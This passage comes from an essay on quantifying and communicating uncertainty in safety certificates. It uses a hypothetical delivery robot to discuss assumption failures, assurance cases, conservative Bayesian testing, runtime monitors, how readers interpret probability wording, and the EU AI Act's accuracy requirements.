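With probabilities of 99%, 93% and 98%, this comes to about 90%. The 98% is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite studies in which hospital staff got the dose wrong in 1–2% of cases, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors. The maker can also use the split to decide where to spend money. For example, paying a second programmer to check the code can reveal a wrong constant, but not that the wheels lock on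 ice.

Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. One analysis, with about 30 steps, put the risk that a collider would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that a one in 10,000 chance of error per step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is more than a million times the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in the argument. It had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. A flawed argument does not always understate the risk, and in this case the corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

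### Can doubt lower the risk?

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a flawed argument can be as likely to exaggerate a danger as to understate it. But when the calculated probability is one in a billion, practically any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the total probability.

At 1%, the answer depends on how the assumptions fail. Some errors do not reduce safety. When Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt a length scale that was five times too short, it mainly learned more slowly. If half of the ways the assumptions can fail cause no violations, the 13% becomes 6.5% and the total about 1.6%. Allowing for false assumptions lowers the total below 1% only if the robot would fail less than 1% of the time, on average, when they are false.

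The certified 1% is also an upper bound. With the correct norm, SafeOpt broke no limits in those simulations, so the first term may be close to zero. In that case the overall probability is about 1.3% instead of 2.2%, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the assumptions are false.

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument could also be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the reported risk of one in a billion is right. The remaining 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million still makes the total risk about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported risk.

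### Where the 90% could come from

One way to estimate this chance is from track records. Journals retract about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but Ord and colleagues cite a model by which the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. The record for certificates may be far worse, because users of SafeOpt routinely replaced the proof's formula with a rule of thumb. A buyer who knows only that a machine uses SafeOpt should therefore assume that the guarantee does not apply until the maker shows otherwise.

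Expert judgement is another source, and often the only one. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that risk managers who can't avoid a decision must use rough and contested probabilities. He also shows how far such judgements can differ. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's management was aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

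Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, tested expert judgement more systematically by asking 12 experts to estimate how often a safety function would fail, at several stages from an initial presentation to a group discussion. Three experts expected a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that the function would fail in fewer than one in 100 uses, but their beliefs as a whole implied a failure probability of one in 100, because the remaining 10% covered much higher failure rates and pulled the average up.

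The probability of failure when the assumptions are false is even harder to estimate, and Bloomfield and colleagues show how to do without it. Suppose an expert will say only that the failure rate is below y with probability 1 − x. In the worst case, the rate is y if the expert is right and 100% if not. The probability of failure on the next use is then at most

$$(1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy.$$

With x = 10% and y = 1%, this bound is 10.9%, five times the 2.2% calculated earlier. To use it to claim an overall failure probability of one in 1,000, the expert's doubt must be below one in 1,000, even if y is zero. The bound is very cautious, since few robots fail every time their assumptions are false. But a maker who wants a lower figure must supply evidence about what happens in those cases, which a certificate does not contain.

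### Confidence in a whole argument

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers justify trusting a system with an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to evidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied part of an assurance case for the claim that an advanced AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part had only seven components, but all of them had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the researchers needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since $0.993^7 \approx 0.95$. They expect this to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about the future.

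Barrett and colleagues also used language models to simulate the experts who estimate these probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong, and the models may all make the same mistakes.

Multiplying the components' probabilities assumes that they are independent. A more cautious method uses Boole's inequality and adds the doubts. For the robot's theory, model and calculation, the doubts of 1%, 7% and 2% add to 10%, almost the same as multiplying gives. Both methods give lower confidence for longer arguments, even if the extra components are backups. For this reason Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either method for general use, although both were part of their earlier work. Their new method depends on why an argument has several parts. Two parts that cover different situations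 must both hold, while two different ways of supporting the same claim can raise confidence in it.

Others doubt that anyone should put numbers on confidence. Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) examined such methods for NASA and gave counterexamples. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the worry that a number conveys false precision, and reply that their own method withstands the counterexamples. They require the argument to pass a logical check before anyone assigns probabilities, and use the numbers mainly to compare options. Comparing options seems a sensible use of the 90% as well. It is too rough to support 2.2% rather than 3%, but good enough to show that a stricter certificate isn't worth the effort.

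### Updating on a clean record

Confidence should rise as the robot works without failures, but the size of the increase depends on the prior. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. With this method, the assessor specifies only a few facts about the prior, then reports the lowest confidence that any prior fitting those facts would give.

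Suppose the assessor is confident to degree a that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most some larger value b. After n independent trials without a failure, the lowest possible confidence is

$$\frac{a\,(1-\epsilon)^n}{a\,(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-a)\,(1-b)^n}.$$

The worst prior puts the good robot exactly at ε and the bad one just above b, where a clean record gives the assessor the least evidence about which robot they have. With a = 90%, ε = 0.1% and b = 1%, 265 clean trials raise the confidence from 90% to 99%.

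This caution can greatly increase the number of tests needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many tests a program must pass without a failure to have a probability of about 99% of handling its next 46 tasks. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 tests are enough. An assessor who keeps only two facts from that prior, the probabilities that the failure rate is below one in a million and below one in 10,000, needs 46,861.

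Some assessors rely on the chance that a program has no faults, an approach that Bloomfield and Rushby mention in their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020). This might be reasonable for a short program that engineers have analysed completely, but it is much less plausible for a learned classifier, and Salako and Muhammad (2026) assume an error rate above zero in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

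Their 2026 paper also allows for doubt about whether trials are independent. The assessor assigns a probability to independence, and if the trials are not independent, each outcome may depend on the previous one. With any doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence that the failure rate is below 1% first rises as failure-free trials accumulate, then falls towards zero.

More clean trials can lower an assessor's confidence in the robot. Suppose it has made 100,000 crossings without braking late. If its failure rate is one in 10,000 and the crossings are independent, the chance of such a run is only about one in 22,000. A worse robot that fails in long clusters, for example whenever there is ice, could easily produce the same run during a dry summer. The longer the run, the better the second explanation fits by comparison. This calculation ignores the possibility that the good robot's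 failure rate is much lower than one in 10,000, and an assessor who could justify some belief in that possibility would lose less confidence. Even so, a clean record in one kind of weather is weak evidence about another kind, however many trials it contains.

Whether a method is conservative also depends on assumptions. In another of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a car's safety monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who doesn't record whether the mistake was a false alarm or a missed danger needs about 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who records the type of mistake, and allows the two types to have different rates, needs about 10 trillion. Both use the worst prior that fits the facts they have, but the first leaves out the type of mistake, which affects the result. Salako and Muhammad conclude that the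 method is conservative only relative to the evidence and statistical model it uses.

### A second argument

Ord and colleagues answer the complaint that doubt can never be removed by noting that a second, independent argument reduces it. If two such arguments support the robot's 1% figure and each has a 10% chance of being unsound, there is a 1% chance that both are unsound. The overall failure probability then falls from 2.2% to about 1.1%.

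If the correlation between their flaws is 0.5, both are unsound 5.5% of the time, and the overall probability is about 1.7%. Correlation is likely when the same engineers supply the inputs. SafeOpt needs a limit on the norm of the stopping curve, and LoSBO needs a limit on its slope. An engineer who doesn't know about ice may well set both limits too low. A test on a wet track by another team would be more independent than a second theorem. Bloomfield and colleagues note that safety standards already recommended a second line of argument but gave no guidance on how much confidence it adds.

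The debate about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider shows how hard it is to judge whether safety arguments are independent. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 analysis for combining three arguments. Black holes should evaporate, any that did not should keep an electric charge that would make their effects visible elsewhere in space, and the survival of old, dense stars rules out the remaining dangerous kinds. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, gives the history behind that analysis. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. A 2003 safety report relied on evaporation. A pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004, and the argument from stars came later. All five members of the collider's safety group came from CERN's own theory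 division.

When people keep finding new arguments for the same conclusion, the arguments may share a flaw in how they were chosen. Multiplying their chances of error would then give much too low a figure for the chance that they are all wrong. Johnson does not conclude, however, that the collider is dangerous.

### Watching the assumptions at run time

So far P(A) has been one number for the robot's whole life. It could instead change with the situation, so that the robot slows down when its assumptions look doubtful. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe this for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. It uses sonar to follow the pipe and to avoid obstacles. Engineers had proved with a verification program that the vehicle completes its mission safely, provided that:

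1. it is in a state that the proof covers;
2. it responds to commands as the model predicts;
3. its estimate of the distance to an obstacle is accurate to within a set limit;
4. its estimate of the pipe's position is accurate to within a set limit;
5. it misses no obstacles;
6. it reports no obstacles that aren't there.

A strong current could violate the second assumption, and murky water could violate several of the others. Each assumption has a monitor that estimates the probability that it holds, and a logical formula combines the estimates. The first, second and fourth assumptions always matter. The fifth also matters when the vehicle detects no obstacle, and the third and sixth matter when it detects one.

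The formula printed in the paper swaps the fifth and sixth assumptions, contrary to the explanation beside it. A monitor built from it would ignore missed obstacles exactly when the vehicle's software registers the way as clear. This is a small example of the calculation errors that Ord and colleagues warn about.

A violated assumption does not always cause an accident, so the combined estimate should be a lower bound on the probability of safety. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this. If the monitor overstates the probability that the assumptions hold by at most e, it also overstates the probability of safety by at most e.

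They then tested the approach on the underwater vehicle with two monitors and measured how far the stated confidence was from the observed frequency of safe outcomes.

| Monitor | Average error | Largest overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Better single monitor | 11 points | 32 points |
| Product of the two | 11 points | 18 points |
| Square of the product | 24 points | None |

Squaring the product removed the overstatement on average over the test runs, but made the monitor too pessimistic. An average error of 11 percentage points is small enough for a useful alarm, but too large for a maker to determine whether the assumptions hold with probability 90% or 99%, as the formula for P(X) requires.

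Multiplying the estimates also assumes that the violations are independent. If all the assumptions must hold and murky water violates several at once, the product understates the chance that they all hold, which errs on the safe side. If one working sensor is enough, as with the delivery robot's two pedestrian detectors, ignoring a shared cause of failure overstates safety.

The alarm can still reduce the robot's risk considerably. Suppose a monitor notices four in five cases in which the assumptions are false, and the robot then stops safely. The overall failure probability falls from 2.2% to

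$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 13\% \approx 1.2\%.$$

If the monitor notices only one case in five, the figure is 1.9%. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on whether the monitor can observe what goes wrong. The underwater vehicle's monitors use sonar readings, not the true distance to an obstacle, so they miss any obstacle that does not appear in the sonar image. Engineers also calibrate the monitors on recorded missions in which they know whether the assumptions held, and this calibration may fail in new waters, as it did for other models under distribution shift. Finally, if an assumption is missing from the list, no monitor checks it.

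Monitoring can't confirm some assumptions. Measurements can show that SafeOpt's norm bound B is too small, but never that it is large enough, because the curve may still drop steeply at a speed the robot has not tried.

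## How to report a guarantee to the people who decide

Suppose a city official has to decide whether 50 delivery robots may use the pavements, and the maker's brochure describes them as "99% safe". That figure doesn't help her make this decision, or settle which streets they may use, what they should do when something goes wrong, or what would make the city withdraw them.

To decide whether to allow the robots, she needs a rough idea of how many people they will endanger. She can't tell from the brochure whether a robot has a 1% chance of braking late at each crossing or over a whole year. If it's at each crossing, and each robot makes 100 crossings a day, the fleet brakes late 50 times a day. If it's the chance that a robot brakes late at all during a year, this happens to about one robot every two years.

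A single average doesn't help her choose streets either, since a robot can do well in most of the city and badly where vans line the kerb. The right fallback depends on which failures make up the 1%. If the robot can detect most of them, it can stop and call an operator. If its braking model is wrong about wet leaves, it has no warning until it slides, and only a lower speed limit set in advance would help.

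She also needs to know how many late stops are too many. If the 1% applies to each crossing and crossings are independent, a robot that meets the claim will brake late five or more times in about one in 300 blocks of 100 crossings. Five per block is therefore a reasonable limit, although a robot that truly brakes late 3% of the time would reach it in only 18% of blocks. If the 1% refers to measuring campaigns, as in the Gaussian process bounds, no number of late stops contradicts the claim.

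### A form with nine lines

The maker could give her the missing information on a short form.

| Line | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| 1. The event bounded | "Safe" can mean no collision, no late braking or a correct prediction, and a bound on one is not a bound on the others |
| 2. The unit: per decision, trip or year | Small risks per decision add up over a trip or a year |
| 3. What the probability is taken over | This determines which observations would count against the claim |
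| 4. Average or per group | A good average can hide a group that the robot always fails |
| 5. Number and source of calibration cases | A small set gives an unreliable margin, and a large set from one district may not suit another |
| 6. Each assumption, marked proved, tested or assumed | The official can see where another test might change the answer |
| 7. Observed error rates, including at new sites | The nominal rate is a calculation, and only a count can show whether it holds somewhere new |
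| 8. The worst group, with its number of cases | The city can keep the robots away from places and times where they do badly |
| 9. When the maker withdraws the guarantee, and what the robot does then | Without a condition set in advance, the maker can explain any failure as part of the 1% |

The marks on line 6 need strict definitions. "Proved" should mean that the statement follows mathematically from other lines on the form. "Tested" should mean that somebody looked for violations and found none, and the entry should describe the test. Everything else is "assumed". Under these definitions, no statement about tyres or pedestrians can be "proved", even if the theorem that uses it is sound.

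### One certificate, filled in

Suppose the maker chose the robot's top speed with SafeOpt. The robot braked for a stationary dummy on dry asphalt, and the algorithm searched for the highest speed that left a clearance of at least 0.5 m. After 20 stops, it selected 5 km/h. The maker computed the width of the error bars, β, with the formula from the proof, using a norm bound of 4 and a failure probability of 1%. This run is invented, but the simulation results in the table come from Fiedler and colleagues.

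| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The algorithm tries or approves a speed at which the true clearance is below 0.5 m |
| Unit | One tuning run of 20 stops |
| Probability taken over | Sensor errors, if the maker repeated the run many times with the same robot on the same track |
| Average or per group | Applies to this robot's braking curve on dry asphalt with an empty cargo box, and to nothing else |
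| Cases | 20 stops on one afternoon, and 200 sensor readings at known distances; no pedestrians |
| Assumptions | Listed separately below |
| Observed error rates | This robot: no failure in one run. Simulations with the correct norm: no failures in 10,000 runs on each of 100 curves, though 30% of the runs never got started. Simulations with a norm four times too small: 0.859% of runs. New sites: none tested |
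| Worst group | Simulations with a norm four times too small: 13.38% of 10,000 runs on the worst curve. Real conditions: unknown, because nobody has tested ice, wet leaves or a full box |
| Withdrawal | The robot stops less than 0.5 m from the dummy in a weekly check, new measurements imply a norm above 4, or the maker changes the tyres, brakes or software. The limit then drops to 3 km/h. On wet or icy ground, or with a loaded box, the robot does not run, because nobody has tested even 3 km/h there |

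The robot made 20 successful stops, but the entry is "no failure in one run" because the guarantee is about whole runs and the maker has done only one. With 95% confidence, one run without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95%. The evidence for the 1% figure therefore comes almost entirely from the theorem and its assumptions.

| Assumption | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| If the next five rows hold, at most 1% of runs fail | Proved | The theorem behind the formula for β |
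| The software uses that formula | Tested | A second programmer recomputed β for all 20 stops |
| The starting speed of 3 km/h is safe | Tested | 30 earlier stops in front of a foam dummy |
| Sensor errors are no more spread out than a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm | Tested | The 200 readings, which would probably miss an error that occurs once in 1,000 |
| Each extra km/h reduces the clearance by at most 0.4 m | Assumed | Braking physics on dry asphalt |
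| The kernel suits the braking curve, and the curve's norm is at most 4 | Assumed | An engineer's judgement |
| The robot brakes on the street as it did on the track | Assumed | None |

The official needs the last row, which has no support. The theorem covers only the tuning run, so it doesn't depend on that row.

The brochure's summary was "The robot is 99% safe at 5 km/h." Adding "under our assumptions" would hardly improve it, because the reader doesn't know the assumptions and would still think the 99% describes the robot. An accurate summary would be "If we repeated our test on dry asphalt many times, then in at least 99% of the repeats we would approve only speeds at which this robot stops half a metre or more from a stationary dummy, provided its braking curve is as smooth as we assumed. We have not tested it with pedestrians or on wet ground."

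That sentence is correct but hard to read, and its main doubt is in the vague phrase "as smooth as we assumed". Experiments on how people read such statements suggest how to improve it.

### What readers make of words and numbers

A maker might avoid numbers and write that the robot is "very unlikely" to fail. The best-studied example of such wording comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments and gives each of its probability terms a fixed numerical range. David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought sentences from its reports conveyed. One sentence described more frequent heat waves as "very likely", which the panel defines as a probability of over 90%. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took it to mean around 70%.

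FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that, in a study of about 10,000 participants, only 27% interpreted the terms as the panel does. That rose to 40% when the numbers appeared beside the words, so most still misread a term with its definition next to it. Participants tended to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. A maker who writes "very unlikely to fail" may therefore make its robot sound more dangerous than it is.

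Professionals also disagree about what words like "likely" mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean a probability of 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* finds that the research it reviews unanimously criticises using such words without numbers. Some readers also reverse the order of the terms.

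Official definitions differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three scales, on which "likely" means 66–100% for the climate panel, 66–90% for the food authority and 60–90% for NATO. The scales are also too coarse for safety certificates. The climate panel's highest term, "virtually certain", starts at 99%, so it applies equally to a robot that fails once in 100 trips and one that fails once in 100 million.

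Where the numbers appear on the page also matters. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the probability terms of the US intelligence services. One group saw the range in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Another could click to open a table of definitions, a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the term, and a fourth had no definitions. Interpretations matched the official ranges 66% of the time with brackets and 32% without definitions. The table and the pop-up text contained the same information as the brackets but did not substantially improve interpretations.

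### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Makers may fear that a range or a caveat will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people in total. In the first, participants read about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000 for unemployment) or a warning that the number was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the numbers was 4.52 for the number alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning.

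The table combines all four experiments. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

| Added to the number | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A range | d = −0.15 | d = −0.03 |
| A verbal warning | d = −0.55 | d = −0.21 |

If answers follow a normal distribution and we pair random readers of the bare number with random readers of the version with a range, the reader of the bare number trusts the number more in about 54% of pairs. If the second reader sees a verbal warning instead of a range, the figure is 65%. The pattern also held on topics on which people disagree. In the fourth experiment, on migration, people with positive and negative attitudes to immigration reacted to the uncertainty in the same way.

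The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw different versions of an article on the unemployment rate. Readers saw the rate as less certain when it was given as 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)", but the range had no measurable effect on their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. The number was the share of infected people aged 70 to 80 who need hospital care, about 17%, with a range of 10% to 34%. Giving the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal warning reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, compared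 current deaths with predicted deaths, which are closer to a failure probability because they concern the future. Giving a range had no significant effect on trust in either case.

Earlier results varied more. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants in a group of older studies took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In focus groups on breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and reduced their trust. A maker should give the range because the official needs it, but shouldn't expect to gain trust by doing so, since Kerr and colleagues never found that admitting uncertainty increased trust.

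A drop in trust can also be justified. As van der Bles and colleagues point out, people who had not realised that a number was uncertain are right to trust it somewhat less once they know. More worryingly, readers hardly noticed how wide the range was. Halving or doubling it did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed to them. A city official might likewise react similarly to "at most 3%" and "at most 11%" unless the maker also expresses them as late stops per year.

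These experiments tested doubt about a number, not doubt about the evidence behind it. Kerr and colleagues call the second kind indirect uncertainty and note that people usually communicate it as a list of caveats. The assumption about the robot's norm belongs there, and neither set of experiments shows how readers react to a list like the one on the form. But the maker can turn some of this doubt into a number. With 90% confidence in the assumptions, the overall failure probability was 2.2%, or at most 10.9% in the worst case. The summary could then become:

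"We estimate that the chance our test approved an unsafe speed for this robot on dry asphalt is about 2%, and at most 11%. We have not tested the robot with pedestrians or on wet ground."

This is shorter, and it replaces the vague proviso with numbers. But both numbers depend on the 90%, which is a judgement, so the form must include where that figure came from.

### Likelihood and confidence on separate scales

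The climate panel keeps the probability of an outcome apart from the strength of the evidence. Its 2010 guidance to authors defines five levels of confidence, from very low to very high, based on the quality and amount of evidence and how far experts agree. Likelihood is a separate scale of probability ranges, so a finding can be "likely" with medium confidence. Authors may leave out the confidence level when it is high or very high.

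This separation would be useful for certificates. Suppose one robot has a certified failure probability of 1% but a 10% chance that its assumptions are false, which gives 2.2% overall. A second has a certified failure probability of 2.2% and assumptions that nobody seriously doubts. The official should treat the robots differently even though their combined figures are equal. A week of tests on wet ground could greatly change the estimate for the first robot, in either direction, but would probably just confirm the estimate for the second. She can use the combined figure if she must decide today, but she needs the two parts if she can ask for more tests.

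Dethier doubts that the panel's likelihoods have a consistent meaning. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* argues that they fit neither a frequentist reading, in which a probability is a long-run share of cases, nor a Bayesian one, because the panel uses both kinds of statistics to calculate them. Dethier takes a likelihood to express only how compatible the evidence is with a statement, according to some method whose scores add up to one. The 99% on a certificate also lacks a consistent meaning when one maker gets it from a posterior and another from a conformal margin. Line 3 of the form doesn't make the two figures comparable, but it gives the official a reason not to rank the robots by them.

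*How the UN’s language around climate change risks is ‘eroding’ public trust* (2025) reports that some of the panel's terms led people in a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 UK residents to think that scientists were "divided" or that predictions were extreme or implausible. The panel's rule about leaving out high confidence may also mislead, since a reader who doesn't know the rule can't tell whether confidence was high or was never assessed. A certificate should always state both the probability and the confidence in it. I would also give confidence as a number with its source, because people can misread "medium confidence" as easily as "likely".

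### What software documentation and clinical checklists contain

Some programmers already publish what their guarantees leave out. Calibrated Explanations' *Calibrated interval semantics* documents a software library that adds calibrated uncertainty to a model's predictions. The page lists the preparation required, the guarantee, the assumptions and the "explicit non-guarantees" for each of the library's three modes. For example, the probabilities may no longer be calibrated if the data drift, and intervals may differ in width between groups of people. The page also includes a warning against merging the three modes into one guarantee statement.

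A robot maker could copy this layout almost unchanged for line 6. But the library's developers don't know what data their users have, so they can't supply observed error rates or name the worst group. Someone has to add those for each product, and a brochure that only repeats the library's guarantee will lack them.

Medicine has more experience with testing at a second site, although it is far from routine. Eniolade cites a review in which fewer than 4% of machine learning studies in healthcare explicitly addressed uncertainty. Eniolade's checklist, which accompanied the test of kidney-disease models whose coverage collapsed at a second hospital, has eight criteria worth up to two points each. Most concern the new site, where coverage must be at least 90% and within five percentage points of coverage at the original hospital. The calibration error must also differ by less than five points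 between groups of patients.

No model scored more than 4 out of 16, and these low scores were the right warning. But each model got two points automatically because the code was public, and four of the five got two more for usually giving a single diagnosis instead of an empty or ambiguous answer. One of those four was the logistic regression that was wrong about three in four Boston patients. A total score can hide this, which is a reason to keep the form's lines separate and not add them up.

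Small samples also limit what such a checklist can show. With 97 patients, a model whose true coverage is exactly 90% would fall short of full marks for coverage about half the time. The diabetes and high-blood-pressure groups were too small to assess, so "worst group" in this test meant the worse of two age groups. Line 8 therefore includes the number of cases.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to declare the systems' accuracy. Under *Article 13* of the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, the instructions for use must give the accuracy that the maker has tested and that users can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. "When appropriate", they must also describe performance for specific groups of people and the data used for training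 and testing. *Article 15* requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Systems that keep learning in use must be designed to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into their future inputs. The article mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but doesn't require them.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some in education and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A maker that lawfully sells at least one unit before the relevant date may generally keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design.

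The regulation also moved machinery to a separate regime, so if the delivery robot counts as machinery, Articles 13 and 15 will not apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add comparable requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The Act does not specify how accurate a system must be. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) found no adopted standard, guideline or court decision defining an "appropriate level of accuracy". They expect the technical standard being prepared to deal mainly with procedure. Their example is an app claimed to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". If one mole in 500 is a melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is also 99.8% accurate but misses every cancer. The researchers recommend reporting separate measures, such as the share of melanomas found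 and the share of alarms that are correct, because combining them hides which errors the maker has chosen to tolerate.

A maker could comply with Articles 13 and 15 and still leave several lines of the form blank. The articles do not mention the unit, what a probability is taken over, or a condition for withdrawing a claim, and they do not require the maker to separate tested assumptions from untested ones. The Act separately requires a plan for monitoring products after sale. Line 9 would fit naturally in the voluntary template for that plan, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027.

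But the articles give the official some grounds to reject "99% safe". Article 13 requires information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear". *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, urges makers to avoid "misleading statements".

### Will anyone read it?

It is hard for a report to be both "concise" and "complete". The filled-in form has nine entries and seven assumptions, and most people will not read it. The experiment by Wintle and colleagues supports this objection, because definitions that were one click away did little good. A long list can also protect the maker more than the public, because if it contains enough exceptions, every accident falls under one of them.

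Reporting the number alone can also harm people who took no part in the decision. If the official reads 1% per crossing as 1% per year, she expects one robot to brake late every two years, but there are about 18,000 late stops a year. Rudner and Toner warn that uncertainty estimates can create a false sense of confidence, and a precise figure without its conditions seems especially likely to do so.

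The two problems mostly concern different readers. An official who signs a contract for 50 robots can spend twenty minutes on a two-page form and refuse to sign if line 9 is empty. Residents will read one sentence at most, so it must contain the range and the most important untested condition. A pedestrian at a crossing won't read anything, so the maker should turn as many caveats as possible into limits that the robot enforces. For example, if the certificate doesn't cover frost, the software can keep the robot in its depot below 3 °C. This works only for conditions that the robot can measure. No sensor can show that the norm bound is large enough, so someone still has to read that line and ask the engineer where the value of 4 came from.
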